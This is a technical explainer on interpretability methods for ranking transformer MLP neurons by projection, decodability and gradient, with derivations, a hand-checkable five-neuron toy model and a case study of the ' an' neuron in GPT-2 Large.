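# Ranking MLP neurons by projection, decodability and gradient

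## What is being ranked, and the three scores

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a neural network's outputs by the internal parts that compute them. In a transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, those parts include the neurons of the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Even a small current model has hundreds of thousands of these neurons, so a researcher who wants to explain one behaviour, such as the choice of "are" over "is" after a plural subject, cannot inspect them all and ranks them instead. Three kinds of score are common. Projection measures how far a neuron's output weights point towards the answer. Decodability measures how well the neuron's activation alone predicts the answer. The gradient measures how much the output changes per small change in the activation. The three scores often put different neurons at the top.

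### Neurons and the output direction

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a vector, which has 4,096 entries in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Each vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP, which works on one position at a time. Both blocks add their output to the vector, and this running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by the unembedding matrix, which has one column per vocabulary token. This gives each token a number, called its logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, present the transformer in this additive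 form because it lets an analyst split each logit into a sum of contributions, one per component.

Inside the MLP, an input matrix multiplies the residual vector x, a nonlinear function acts on each entry of the result separately, and an output matrix maps the entries back to the residual stream. Each entry after the nonlinearity is a neuron, and its value on a given token is the neuron's activation, a_n. The neuron's column of the output matrix is its write vector, w_n. So the MLP's output is

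MLP(x) = Σ_n a_n w_n + b,

where b is a bias that many recent models leave out. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, accordingly treat a neuron as a pair of weight vectors: a key weight, which fixes the inputs that activate it, and a value weight, which is the write vector.

Llama and many other current models use a gated MLP, in which the activation a_n is the product of a linear function of x and a second linear function of x passed through a smooth nonlinearity. This product can be strongly negative, unlike the output of the older ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A neuron in a gated MLP can therefore push the output in either direction along its write vector.

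Ferrando and colleagues give the usual argument for ranking neurons rather than arbitrary directions in the MLP's hidden space. Without the nonlinearity, one could rotate the hidden vector and undo the rotation in the output matrix, and the network would still compute the same function, so its individual coordinates would be arbitrary. A nonlinearity that acts on each entry separately breaks this symmetry, which gives some reason to treat single neurons as natural units. But networks seem to represent more features than they have neurons, and one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Some studies instead score the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a large set of learned directions, only a few of which are active at once. Each of these directions is an SAE feature.

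All three scores refer to a single number, the output metric m. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, study Llama 3.1 8B on pairs of sentence openings such as "The parents", which calls for "are", and "The parent", which calls for "is". For this pair the metric is

m = logit("are") − logit("is").

The logit difference is a better target than a single logit because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the value of one logit has no meaning by itself. Each logit is the dot product of the final residual vector with an unembedding column. The logit difference is therefore the dot product of that vector with the output direction u, which is the column for "are" minus the column for "is". A classifier also has an output direction. In the small transformers of *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*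 (2026), which sort elliptic curves into two classes, u is the difference between the two classes' readout vectors.

Just before unembedding, the model divides the residual vector by a measure of the vector's size. If we treat this divisor as a constant, we can absorb it and the learned scaling weights into u, which makes m linear in everything the layers have added. But the divisor depends on every neuron's output, so m is exactly linear only if we hold the divisor fixed.

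### Projection, decodability, gradient

| Score | Formula | What it takes to compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct projection | w_n·u | Weights only |
| Direct contribution | a_n(w_n·u) | Weights and one forward pass |
| Decodability | AUROC, Fisher score or probe weight | Forward passes on labelled inputs; for a probe, also a fit |
| Gradient score | ∂m/∂a_n | One forward and one backward pass |
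| Gradient times change | (a′_n − a_n) ∂m/∂a_n | The same, plus a forward pass if the baseline a′_n comes from another input |

The direct projection w_n·u is the amount that one unit of neuron n's activation adds to m if nothing downstream changes in response. Multiplying a layer's output matrix by u once gives the projection for every neuron in that layer. The calculation uses no input, so the ranking is the same for every prompt, including prompts on which a neuron is inactive. The cosine version, geometric alignment, divides the projection by the lengths of w_n and u. Since u is the same for every neuron, the two rankings can differ only because the lengths of w_n differ.

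Those lengths depend partly on an arbitrary choice of scale. In an MLP with ReLU, one can double a neuron's input weights (and its input bias, if it has one) and halve its write vector without changing the network's output. This halves the projection but leaves the cosine unchanged. In a gated MLP, one can also flip the signs of the linear term and the write vector together, which reverses the sign of both the projection and the cosine without changing the output. A negative projection in Llama therefore does not by itself show that a neuron favours "is". The product a_n(w_n·u) is unaffected by these changes, but computing it requires a forward pass. Ferrando and colleagues give this product as a neuron's direct logit attribution, here taken for a difference of two logits. For next-token prediction, it applies only at the last position, since a neuron at an earlier token can affect the final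 logits only through attention in later layers.

Decodability measures how well a neuron's activation separates labelled inputs, without using the output weights. One runs the model on inputs such as sentences with plural and singular subjects and records a_n on each. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a random plural input gives a higher activation than a random singular one, with ties counted as half; 0.5 is chance. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of protein language models, computes AUROC by taking every distinct activation value as a threshold and finding the true-positive and false-positive rates at each. It uses 1 − AUROC for neurons whose activations are mostly negative, so that a neuron whose activation is lower when a concept is present can also score highly. *ExpertLens* (2025) also treats each neuron as a separate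 binary classifier, but scores it by the area under the precision-recall curve and keeps the neurons above a chosen threshold.

The Fisher score is cheaper still. With class means μ_0 and μ_1 and variances σ_0² and σ_1² of the activation, *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* defines it as

F_n = |μ_0 − μ_1| / √((σ_0² + σ_1²)/2).

*When Answers Stray from Questions* (2026), on detecting hallucinations, uses a squared form, (μ_1 − μ_0)² / (σ_1² + σ_0² + ε), where the small constant ε prevents division by zero. Apart from ε this equals F_n²/2, so the two forms rank neurons identically. If the activations are normally distributed within each class, the AUROC (or 1 − AUROC, for a neuron with a lower mean in class 1) is Φ(F_n/√2), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. An F_n of 1 then corresponds to 0.76 and an F_n of 2 to 0.92. This relation can fail for real activations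 after a ReLU, because many of them are zero. For example, a neuron that fires at a fixed strength on a tenth of plural inputs and never on singular ones has an F_n of 0.47, which would correspond to an AUROC of 0.63 under the normal assumption, but its actual AUROC is 0.55, barely above chance.

A joint probe fits a linear classifier to predict the label from all the activations at once, then ranks neurons by the absolute size of their weights. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) compares several versions. The ranking depends on the penalty used in the fit. An L1 penalty drives most weights to zero, so of two neurons with the same information it may keep one and discard the other. An L2 penalty tends to share the weight between them. A neuron with an informative activation can therefore get a low weight because the classifier can predict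 the label without it.

A successful probe is also weak evidence about the model. Fan and colleagues trained a part-of-speech classifier on 100 units of BERT, an earlier language model. Accuracy was 0.95 to 0.98 with four methods of choosing the units and 0.92 with a random choice, so much of the information was available in almost any set of units. Ferrando and colleagues stress that even a perfect probe shows only a correlation between activations and labels, not that the model's own prediction depends on it.

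The gradient score ∂m/∂a_n measures how m would respond to a small change in neuron n's activation in the model's own computation. A single backward pass computes it for every neuron at every token position, and it accounts for every path from the neuron to the output through all later layers. It holds only for the given prompt and for small changes. It can be large even for a neuron whose activation is zero, because it measures the effect of slightly changing the activation rather than the effect of the current activation.

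Multiplying the gradient by a change in activation gives an estimate of the neuron's importance. If a_n is the activation on "The parents" and a′_n the activation on "The parent", then (a′_n − a_n) ∂m/∂a_n estimates how much m would change if the neuron took its value from the other sentence. This method is called attribution patching. For a pair of prompts, it needs two forward passes and one backward pass, however many neurons there are (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *AtP*). If the baseline is zero, it doesn't need the second forward pass. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes the estimate as a first-order Taylor expansion of the true effect, so its error comes from the curvature that a linear approximation ignores. Two refinements discussed later, integrated gradients and RelP, compute the derivative differently.

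### Ablation and patching

The true effect in question is the result of an intervention. One runs the model on a prompt, overwrites a single activation, lets the rest of the network recompute, and records the change in m:

Δ_n = m(with a_n set to a′_n) − m(unmodified).

Ablation replaces the neuron's value with zero or with its mean over some dataset, and patching replaces it with the neuron's value on another input. Zero is the simplest choice but the least reliable, because if the activation is rarely near zero in normal use, setting it to zero puts the later layers in a state that never otherwise occurs. If any of the three scores is used to claim that a neuron matters to the output, the claim should be checked by ablation or patching, because the scores are computed without changing the neuron and measuring the effect.

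Δ_n measures the total effect, through all paths. The direct effect is the part that reaches the logits without passing through any later layer, and holding the later layers' outputs at their original values isolates it. The rest is the indirect effect. Since the two parts can have opposite signs, a component can have a large direct effect and a total effect near zero. Kramár and colleagues computed the ratio of direct to total effect for components that the gradient estimate had wrongly ranked low. One of the worst cases had a ratio of 12.2, so later layers cancelled nearly all of its direct effect. Over all components the median ratio was 0, presumably because most of them are at earlier token positions and have no direct path. Later layers can also compensate when an experimenter removes a component, which is known as self-repair, so even the total effect may understate what the component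 does in normal operation.

Although intervention is the standard, researchers use the scores because a full sweep of interventions needs a separate forward pass for each neuron. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 32 layers with an MLP width of 14,336 for the 8-billion-parameter model, which makes 458,752 neurons at each token position and about 470 million on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. For DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, Kramár and colleagues put the count at 2.7 billion on a prompt of that length. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that patching all 14,336 neurons of one layer in Gemma-2-9B took 53 to 125 seconds per prompt, depending on the task, against about 0.3 seconds for the gradient estimate. At that rate, patching 32 such layers would take between half an hour and a little over an hour for a single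 prompt, and a stable average needs many prompts. The usual compromise is to choose candidates with a fast score and patch only those, which works as long as the score does not rank an important neuron low.

Even an exact measurement of a neuron's importance depends on the intervention and the metric, as Zhang, Zheng and Wang note, and it also depends on the inputs. If a neuron fires equally on "The parents" and "The parent", patching its activation from one sentence into the other has no effect, but setting it to zero may ruin the prediction. A neuron that raises the logits of "are" and "is" by the same amount does not change the logit difference, though it makes both words more probable relative to the rest of the vocabulary. A neuron that helps on some prompts and hurts on others can have an average effect of zero, which is why Kramár and colleagues take absolute values of the gradient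 estimates before averaging over prompt pairs. So a projection or probe that disagrees with ablation is not necessarily wrong, because the two may measure different things.

### Comparing two rankings

Two measures of agreement recur. Spearman's rank correlation uses the full list. With d_n the difference between a neuron's two ranks, and no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ_n d_n² / (N(N² − 1)),

which is 1 for identical orders, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Every neuron has the same weight in it, and this is a drawback where a few dozen neurons do the work and the order of the others is mostly noise. Two scores could select the same top 20 out of 14,336 and still have a correlation near zero. One must also decide whether to rank by signed or absolute value, since a strong push towards "is" comes last in the first case and near the top in the second.

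Top-k overlap is the number of neurons that appear in the top k of both lists. If two rankings of N neurons are unrelated, each neuron in one top k has a k/N chance of being in the other, so the expected overlap is k²/N. For the top 100 within one Llama layer, that is 0.7 neurons, and chance alone would produce an overlap of four or more in fewer than 1% of cases. For the top 100 in the whole model, the expected overlap is 0.02. An overlap of five neurons in a hundred is therefore far above chance but still poor agreement, and a study that reports only one of these facts can mislead. Some authors divide the overlap by the number of distinct neurons in the two lists combined (intersection over union) to get a number between 0 and 1.

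Fan and colleagues used intersection over union to compare six ways of ranking BERT's units for parts of speech, all of them decodability scores. The method closest to the others had an average intersection over union of 0.27 with them, compared with 0.02 for a random ranking. At 0.27, two lists share roughly two fifths of their neurons. Decodability scores computed on the same model for the same labels therefore disagree about more than half of the top neurons, and a disagreement between a probe and a gradient has to be judged against that baseline.

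## How the three scores are related: derivation and worked example

The gradient score is a projection of the neuron's write vector, and differs from the direct projection only because its direction takes the later layers into account. Decodability doesn't involve the write vector. Both facts follow from the definitions in a few lines, and a model with five neurons is enough to show how much the scores can differ.

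### The gradient as a projection

Take a neuron n in some layer's MLP, at one token position, and let h be the residual vector at that position just after the layer. The vector h is a sum in which n contributes the term a_n w_n. If we raise a_n by a small amount ε, h therefore moves by exactly ε w_n. The other neurons in the layer keep their values, since they depend only on earlier computation. Everything later in the network depends on neuron n only through h, so the chain rule gives

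∂m/∂a_n = w_n·g, where g = ∂m/∂h.

Each entry of g is the rate at which the output metric m changes with one coordinate of the residual stream. All neurons in a layer share the same g at a given position. Once a backward pass has reached the layer, multiplying the output matrix by g once gives all 14,336 gradient scores in a Llama 3 8B layer, just as multiplying it by u gives all the direct projections.

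The vector g is closely related to u. With the final normalisation held fixed, m = u·h_final, where h_final is the residual vector from which the model computes its prediction. A small change δ in h changes h_final by Jδ, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of h_final with respect to h. So m changes by u·(Jδ), which equals (Jᵀu)·δ, and hence

g = Jᵀu.

The transposed Jacobian maps the output direction from the end of the network back to the neuron's layer. *J-CoT* (2026), a study of reasoning inside the residual stream, describes this operation as pulling output directions back to an earlier layer. If we replace J with the identity matrix, g becomes u and the gradient score becomes the direct projection. This is equivalent to deleting every later layer and passing h straight to the unembedding.

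The logit lens, a common way of reading intermediate activations, makes the same substitution by applying the unembedding matrix to them directly. Zhang and colleagues say its main limitation is that it assumes intermediate states share a vector space with the output vocabulary. Ranking the neurons in a layer requires only that Jᵀu point in roughly the same direction as u.

No layers follow the last MLP, so J is the identity and the two scores are the same for every neuron at the final position if we ignore normalisation.

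In earlier layers, the agreement depends on the angle between u and g. If the write vectors were spread evenly over all directions, the correlation between w_n·u and w_n·g across a layer's neurons would be about cos(u, g). Real write vectors aren't spread evenly, but the cosine is a useful first guess at how similar the two rankings will be. The length of g doesn't affect the order within a layer, but it does matter when neurons from several layers are ranked together.

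### Direct and indirect terms

Every later block adds its output to the residual stream. At the final position, h_final is therefore h plus everything the later layers add, and J = I + R, where R is the derivative of those additions with respect to h. This splits the gradient in two:

∂m/∂a_n = w_n·u + w_n·(Rᵀu).

The first term is the direct projection, and the second is the indirect effect per unit of activation, through all later layers together. Suppose the only later block is a ReLU MLP that reads the stream without normalising it. If v_k is the vector of input weights of neuron k in that MLP, then

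∂m/∂a_n = w_n·u + Σ_k (w_n·v_k)(w_k·u),

where the sum runs over the later neurons that are currently on. The factor w_n·v_k measures how strongly neuron n drives neuron k, and w_k·u is k's own projection. A neuron with no projection can thus have a large gradient by driving neurons that do have one. It can also have a large projection and no gradient, if the two terms cancel.

With more layers, the gradient has one term for each route through them. A route can pass through or skip each later block, so k blocks give 2^k routes. A neuron in the first layer of Llama 3 8B has 62 attention and MLP blocks above it, giving more than four billion billion routes even before we count movement between token positions. A backward pass sums these terms without listing them, because it works back one block at a time.

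J has no identity part at earlier token positions, so a neuron's gradient there is entirely indirect. Kramár and colleagues found a median ratio of direct to total effect of 0.77 among components with any direct effect. The direct term is therefore often a large part of the total at the final position, but we can't tell from the median how often the direct term is misleading.

R also depends on the input, through which neurons are on, the attention pattern and the normalisation in each layer. So g varies from prompt to prompt, whereas u depends only on which two words we compare.

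### Decodability and the missing write vector

In a ReLU MLP, the activation of neuron n is a_n = ReLU(v_n·x + b_n), where x is the MLP's input and b_n is the neuron's bias. AUROC and the Fisher score depend only on these activations and the labels, not on w_n or any later weight. Reversing w_n or setting it to zero would therefore reverse or remove the neuron's effect on the output without changing its decodability. The decodability of other neurons in the same or earlier layers would also stay the same, but that of later neurons could change because neuron n contributes to their inputs.

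If decodable neurons do tend to have large projections, the reason must lie in training. Consider the last MLP of a two-class classifier whose output m is the logit difference. Let y be the label, 0 or 1, and p the predicted probability of class 1. With the usual cross-entropy loss and learning rate η, and with normalisation again ignored, a step of gradient descent changes the write vector by

Δw_n = η E[a_n(y − p)] u,

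where E is the average over training inputs. The write vector moves towards u if the neuron is active on inputs where the network still underestimates class 1. But if other neurons already produce the right answer, y − p is close to zero and even a perfectly informative neuron gets almost no push. Training can therefore leave many decodable neurons with small projections, especially where the information is redundant.

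### Rescaling a neuron

The two kinds of score also respond differently when a neuron's activation is rescaled. The earlier example of doubling a ReLU neuron's input weights and halving its write vector works for any positive factor c. If we multiply the input weights and bias by c and divide w_n by c, a_n becomes c·a_n and the product a_n w_n stays the same. Every later activation is therefore unchanged, as are u and g.

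| Quantity | After rescaling by c |
| --- | --- |
| Direct projection, w_n·u | Divided by c |
| Gradient score, w_n·g | Divided by c |
| Cosine of w_n with u, or with g | Unchanged |
| AUROC and Fisher score | Unchanged |
| Direct contribution, a_n(w_n·u) | Unchanged |
| Gradient times change | Unchanged |
| Measured effect of resetting the neuron | Unchanged |

Rescaling with c = 0.01 would move almost any neuron with a positive gradient to the top of a raw gradient ranking, and c = 100 would move it far down, although the network computes the same function in both cases. Raw projections have the same defect. An importance score for neurons in a ReLU network should not change under rescaling. The weights of a joint probe do change, unless the activations are standardised first.

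The cosine avoids the problem by discarding size, so a neuron that adds a tiny vector to the stream gets the same cosine as one that adds a large vector in the same direction. Gradient times change keeps the size, because the change in activation grows by the factor c as the gradient shrinks by the same factor.

In a gated MLP like Llama's, rescaling the linear factor alone gives the same result. The symmetry fails in GPT-2, which uses GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, because GELU(cz) is not c·GELU(z). GPT-2's activations have a definite scale, but a change of one unit may still be routine for one neuron and enormous for another.

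A similar argument applies to whole layers. Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, points out that a network's residual stream at a given layer can be rescaled by any positive factor in another network that computes the same function. The Jacobian from that layer to the end then shrinks by the factor by which the residual stream grows, so Mazaheri concludes that the Jacobian's raw size supports no claim about the model. The length of g has the same weakness, but the gradient score does not, because the write vectors grow as g shrinks.

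### A model with five neurons

The following network is small enough to check by hand. Its residual stream has three dimensions and starts at zero, and the output direction is u = (1, 0, 0), so m is the first coordinate of the final stream. Layer 1 has four neurons, with these write vectors:

- A writes (2, 0, 0).
- B writes (0, 1, 0).
- C writes (0, 0, 1).
- D writes (1, −1/3, 0).

A is always 0. The other three are 1 on inputs of class 1 and 0 on inputs of class 0. Layer 2 has a single neuron, E = ReLU(3x₂ + 0.5), where x₂ is the second coordinate of the stream, and E writes (1, 0, 0).

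On a class 1 input, B, C and D together bring the stream to (1, 2/3, 1). E is then 3 × 2/3 + 0.5 = 2.5, and adding this to the first coordinate gives m = 3.5. On a class 0 input, layer 1 adds nothing, so E and m are both 0.5.

We compute the gradients on the class 1 input backwards from the output. After layer 2, g is u, so E's gradient is 1. After layer 1, a unit increase in the first coordinate raises m by 1, and a small increase in the second raises E, and therefore m, by three times that increase. Nothing reads the third coordinate, so changing it doesn't affect m. So g = (1, 3, 0) for the layer 1 neurons, and each neuron's gradient is the dot product of its write vector with g.

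In the table, gradient times change uses the neuron's class 1 value minus its class 0 value as the change, so a positive number is a predicted drop in m. The last column gives the actual drop after resetting only that neuron and recomputing the rest.

| Neuron | Projection | AUROC | Gradient | Gradient times change | Measured drop in m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
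| B | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.5 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Only neurons B and E have any measured effect. Projection ranks A first and B tied for last. AUROC cannot separate B and E from C and D, and the raw gradient ranks A above E. Gradient times change ranks the neurons correctly but gets one value wrong.

A has the largest projection and a large gradient because both scores are rates per unit of activation. Its effect is zero because it never fires, and neither score includes the activation. The scores are still accurate for what a unit of activation in A would do, so forcing A on would be a good way to raise m artificially.

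B writes nothing along u, so its direct term is 0. Its whole effect goes through E, which reads the second coordinate, so the indirect term is 3.

C has the same activations as B on every input, so no decodability score can distinguish them, whatever the probe or the size of the dataset. But E reads what B writes, while nothing reads the dimension C writes into. A joint probe with an L2 penalty would give B, C and D equal weights and E twice as much, because E's activation differs by 2 between the classes and theirs by 1.

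For D, the direct and indirect terms cancel. Each unit of D adds 1 to m directly, but it also lowers x₂ by 1/3, which lowers E by 1 and therefore m by 1. The gradient is therefore zero. The measured drop is also zero, because resetting D raises E by 1, which offsets the loss of D's direct contribution.

E is in the last layer, so its projection equals its gradient. Its activation is 0.5 on a class 0 input, so resetting it to that value removes 2 of its 2.5 units.

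Direct contributions have the advantage, not shown in the table, that they add up to the difference in m between the classes. If we multiply each projection by the neuron's change in activation, A, B and C get 0, D gets 1 and E gets 2. The total is 3, which is exactly that difference. The measured drops add up to 4.5 because a neuron's total effect includes everything that depends on it. Most of what we remove by resetting B is activity in E, which we count again when we reset E. Direct contributions instead divide the output among the neurons that wrote it. If the question is which neurons wrote the answer into the stream, D and E is a correct reply, even though resetting D changes nothing.

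### Why the estimate for B is too high

The gradient predicts a drop of 3 for B, and the true drop is 2.5. With the other layer 1 neurons at their class 1 values, m depends on B's activation b as follows:

m(b) = 1 + ReLU(3b − 0.5).

As b falls from 1, m falls three times as fast until b reaches 1/6. E then switches off, and the rest of the reset to zero has no effect on m. The drop in m therefore follows a concave curve, steep at first and then flat. The gradient is the slope at b = 1, and the estimate is too high because it extends that slope to b = 0. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) shows a similar curve for a connection in a real model, where the linear estimate was too high for the same reason.

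The estimates for layer 1 are correct in total, since they sum to 3 and resetting all four neurons together lowers m by 3. With D reset as well, the second coordinate falls to 0 instead of −1/3, and E stays on. B's estimate is wrong only when an experiment resets B but not D.

The accuracy of the gradient estimate also depends on the direction of patching. On a class 0 input, E is 0.5, so it is on and g is again (1, 3, 0). Setting B to 1 raises m by exactly 3, as predicted. Setting D to 1 changes the stream to (1, −1/3, 0), which switches E off and raises m from 0.5 to 1. The gradient for D is 0, so the estimate misses this effect of 0.5 entirely.

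D's case is the more serious error for anyone who uses the gradient to choose candidates, because they will never ablate a neuron that scores zero. Kramár and colleagues trace some of the false negatives in their experiments to this cancellation between direct and indirect gradients. Their remedy is to set the gradient through a later layer to zero, which disturbs the cancellation. If we do this to layer 2 in the toy model, D's gradient becomes 1 and D is shortlisted, but D is also shortlisted for the class 1 input, where resetting it has no effect.

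Integrated gradients average the slope along the path between the two activation values. For B, the slope is 3 over five sixths of the path and 0 over the rest, which gives 2.5. For D on the class 0 input, it is 0 over the first half and 1 over the second, which gives 0.5. Both results are exact because the integral of a derivative equals the difference between the function's values at the endpoints. In practice, one uses a limited number of steps. Arora and colleagues use ten, which would give 2.7 for B if the steps were evenly spaced and ended at b = 1.

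A correction for curvature at the starting point would not help here, because the graph of m(b) is straight at b = 1. Its second derivative is zero there, and its slope changes only at a single point some distance away. *When Attribution Patching Lies* tests its second-order method on neurons in GELU models, whose response bends gradually, so the method has more curvature to use at the starting point.

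### A direction averaged over inputs

Averaging the Jacobian over many inputs is a compromise between u, which ignores the later layers, and g, which needs a backward pass for every prompt. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) did this for Anthropic's Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They ran 1,000 text sequences of 128 tokens, took the derivative of the residual stream near the end of the network with respect to the stream at each earlier layer, and averaged over prompts and token positions to get one matrix per layer, J̄. Their method, the Jacobian lens, multiplies an activation by J̄ and then applies the unembedding to produce a list of words that such an activation tends to promote.

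The matrix this method uses to read whole activations can also score neurons. Its transpose maps an output direction u back to the layer, as ḡ = J̄ᵀu. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) gives the direction for a single vocabulary item in this form, including the final normalisation's learned scaling where needed. Like the direct projection, the score w_n·ḡ needs no further backward passes once the matrix is computed, and like the gradient, it takes the later layers into account. Because a dot product is linear, the score equals the mean of the ordinary gradient scores over the inputs and positions averaged in J̄. In Gurnee and colleagues' version, those positions include later tokens, so the score covers words the model might produce later as well as the next one.

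Their measurements give some idea of how much the later layers matter at each depth. They compared the Jacobian lens direction for each vocabulary token with its plain unembedding direction. The two were nearly orthogonal in roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The mean cosine rose to around 0.7 a little past the middle of the network and approached 1 in the last few layers. In that first third, a ranking of neurons by direct projection would be almost unrelated to a ranking by average gradient if the write vectors were evenly spread. However, these cosines are for single tokens, and a logit difference uses the difference between two tokens' vectors, which could behave differently.

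Causal evidence also favours the averaged direction. On questions that require an unstated intermediate step, Gurnee and colleagues removed the component of the residual stream along the direction for the intermediate concept. Removing the Jacobian lens direction changed the model's output distribution about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, as removing the logit lens direction. This supports ḡ over u as a guide to what later layers use, but the experiment tested directions in the stream rather than a ranking of neurons.

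The stated reason for averaging is that the Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general disposition to express a concept with its particular use of that concept in the current context. Removing the particular use is sensible when producing a list of words that describes an activation, but it discards part of what one wants to know when ranking the neurons behind one answer.

In the toy model, averaging g hides how the gradients for B and D vary between inputs. Suppose that D fires without B on a third of inputs. E is then off, and g is (1, 0, 0). On the other inputs g is (1, 3, 0), so the average is (1, 2, 0). B therefore gets a score of 2, although its gradient is 3 on some inputs and 0 on the rest. D gets a score of 1/3, although its gradient is always either 0 or 1.

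Averaging within groups of similar inputs can lose less information. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), on detecting hidden behaviours introduced by fine-tuning, sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each, and combines the eight averages with signed weights. In the toy model, two clusters, one with E on and one with E off, would recover both values of g exactly. A real layer is followed by many thousands of neurons that can be on or off in different combinations, so eight averages can only approximate the gradient on a given prompt.

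## The “ an” neuron in GPT-2 Large: projection confirmed by intervention

In the toy model, neuron E had a positive projection, a perfect AUROC and a positive gradient, and resetting it lowered the output. *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2* (Miller and Neo, 2023) describes a neuron in GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model from 2019, that comes close to this case. Miller and Neo wanted to know how the model chooses between "a" and "an" when the choice depends on the following word, which the model has not yet produced.

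### Patching by layer, then by neuron

They first needed a prompt on which the model prefers " an" (the token includes the leading space). Finding one was so hard that they gave up on GPT-2 Small and used GPT-2 Large. Their prompt was a sentence about picking a pear from a pear tree, followed by "I climbed up the apple tree and picked". GPT-2 Large gave " an" a 64% probability of coming next. Without the first sentence, it preferred other continuations, such as "up".

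The output metric was m = logit(" an") − logit(" a"). When Miller and Neo applied the logit lens after each layer, m jumped at the MLP of layer 31, in a model whose layers run from 0 to 35. To test this causally, they changed "apple" to "lemon", which makes " a" the better guess. They then ran the lemon prompt many times, each time replacing the output of one attention block or MLP with its output from the apple prompt, and scored each patch by

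recovery = (m_patched − m_lemon) / (m_apple − m_lemon).

A recovery of 1 means the patch restored the whole difference, 0 means it had no effect, and a negative value means it made things worse. The MLPs in layers 0 and 31 stood out. The layer 0 MLP matters for almost everything GPT-2 does, so the researchers concentrated on layer 31 and patched its neurons one at a time. Neuron 892 alone recovered 50% of the difference and the whole MLP recovered 49%, so the layer's other 5,119 neurons added nothing overall.

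This experiment shows that the neuron's activation is enough to restore half of the difference on the lemon prompt, but not how much m would fall if one removed the neuron on the apple prompt. The hackathon version included an ablation that reversed the sign of the activation instead of setting it to zero. A judge who signed as Neel objected to this on the entry's page, *We Discovered An Neuron*, posted by clementneo. GPT-2's activations are never strongly negative, so reversing the sign puts the network in an unnatural state. The judge found the patching convincing and the rest of the evidence weaker.

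### What the neuron writes and when it fires

Miller and Neo found neuron 892 by patching and only then looked at its write vector. They call the dot product of a write vector and a token's embedding "congruence". In GPT-2, the embedding is also the token's unembedding column. Neuron 892 has a far higher projection onto " an" than onto comparison tokens such as " any" and " had". The other tokens it promotes include "An", " An" and "an". Its projection onto " an" is also well above that of any other of the model's 184,320 neurons. If projection and patching were unrelated, the neuron found by patching would have a 1 in 184,320 chance of ranking first.

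Congruence with " an" doesn't measure a neuron's effect on " a", so it doesn't by itself show that the neuron raises m. The patching result shows that neuron 892 does raise m.

To see how well the activation predicts the token, they ran about 10 million tokens of mixed text through the model, grouped the positions by the neuron's activation, and counted how often " an" was the model's top prediction. The share rose somewhat noisily with activation until " an" was always the top prediction. In the comments, they said this almost always happens at an activation of about 10.

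The plot shows decodability of the model's choice, not of the text. The word " an" occurred 12,000 times in the dataset, but the model ranked it first only 1,500 times, so its top prediction was right for at most one occurrence in eight. The plot also doesn't show how often the model predicts " an" when the neuron is inactive. Miller and Neo suspect this happens, since some other neurons have fairly high projections onto the same token.

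Decodability does not depend on the write vector, so its agreement with projection needs a separate explanation. In the comments, Miller and Neo explain that the neuron's input weights also align with " an", though less closely than its write vector does. The neuron therefore activates when the residual stream is already partly aligned with " an", and increases that alignment. They suggest that it is at least partly a "signal boosting" neuron. The stream begins to align with the neuron's input weights around layer 16, and no single earlier layer accounts for much of the alignment. The neuron thus provides a large part of the final increase towards " an", but many earlier layers contribute to determining that "apple" needs "an".

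The agreement between projection and patching is easier to explain because only four layers follow layer 31. Indirect effects have few layers in which to build up, so the gradient should be close to the direct projection. Later layers can still matter, though. On the logit lens, layer 31 seemed to account for the whole difference, but patching it recovered only half. Miller and Neo guess that on the lemon prompt the MLP in layer 33 pushes the output towards " a", and that the patch leaves this effect in place. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), the late neurons that suppress a set of related tokens typically come in later layers than the ones that promote such a set, so partial cancellation near the end of the network would not be surprising. The hackathon judge asked how much of neuron 892's effect was direct and how much went through later layers. Miller and Neo did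 not separate the two or compute a gradient, so the agreement with the gradient score is inferred from the neuron's depth.

### Searching for other neurons by projection

If projection can pick out neuron 892, it might also find neurons for other tokens without any patching. Miller and Neo first searched for tokens whose top neuron scored much higher than the second. They tested one result, neuron 1921 in layer 28, which the search had matched with " though", but its activation predicted that word poorly. The neuron also promotes " however", and cases where the model preferred " however" were counted as misses in the plot.

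They then required the neuron to lead all others for the token and the token to lead all others for the neuron. They ranked the pairs by the product of the two leads, and neuron 4142 in layer 33 came first with the token "i". In all five of the highest-ranked pairs, the neuron's activation strongly predicted the model's choice of the token. One of the five tokens was "an" without a leading space, which has its own neuron in layer 34.

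The first search failed in the one reported case, and the second succeeded in all five. These are too few cases to estimate a failure rate. Even if the five pairs were a random sample, five successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 45% at 95% confidence, and these were the best five on the list. The five pairs were checked only by activation, and the causal evidence covers one neuron on one prompt.

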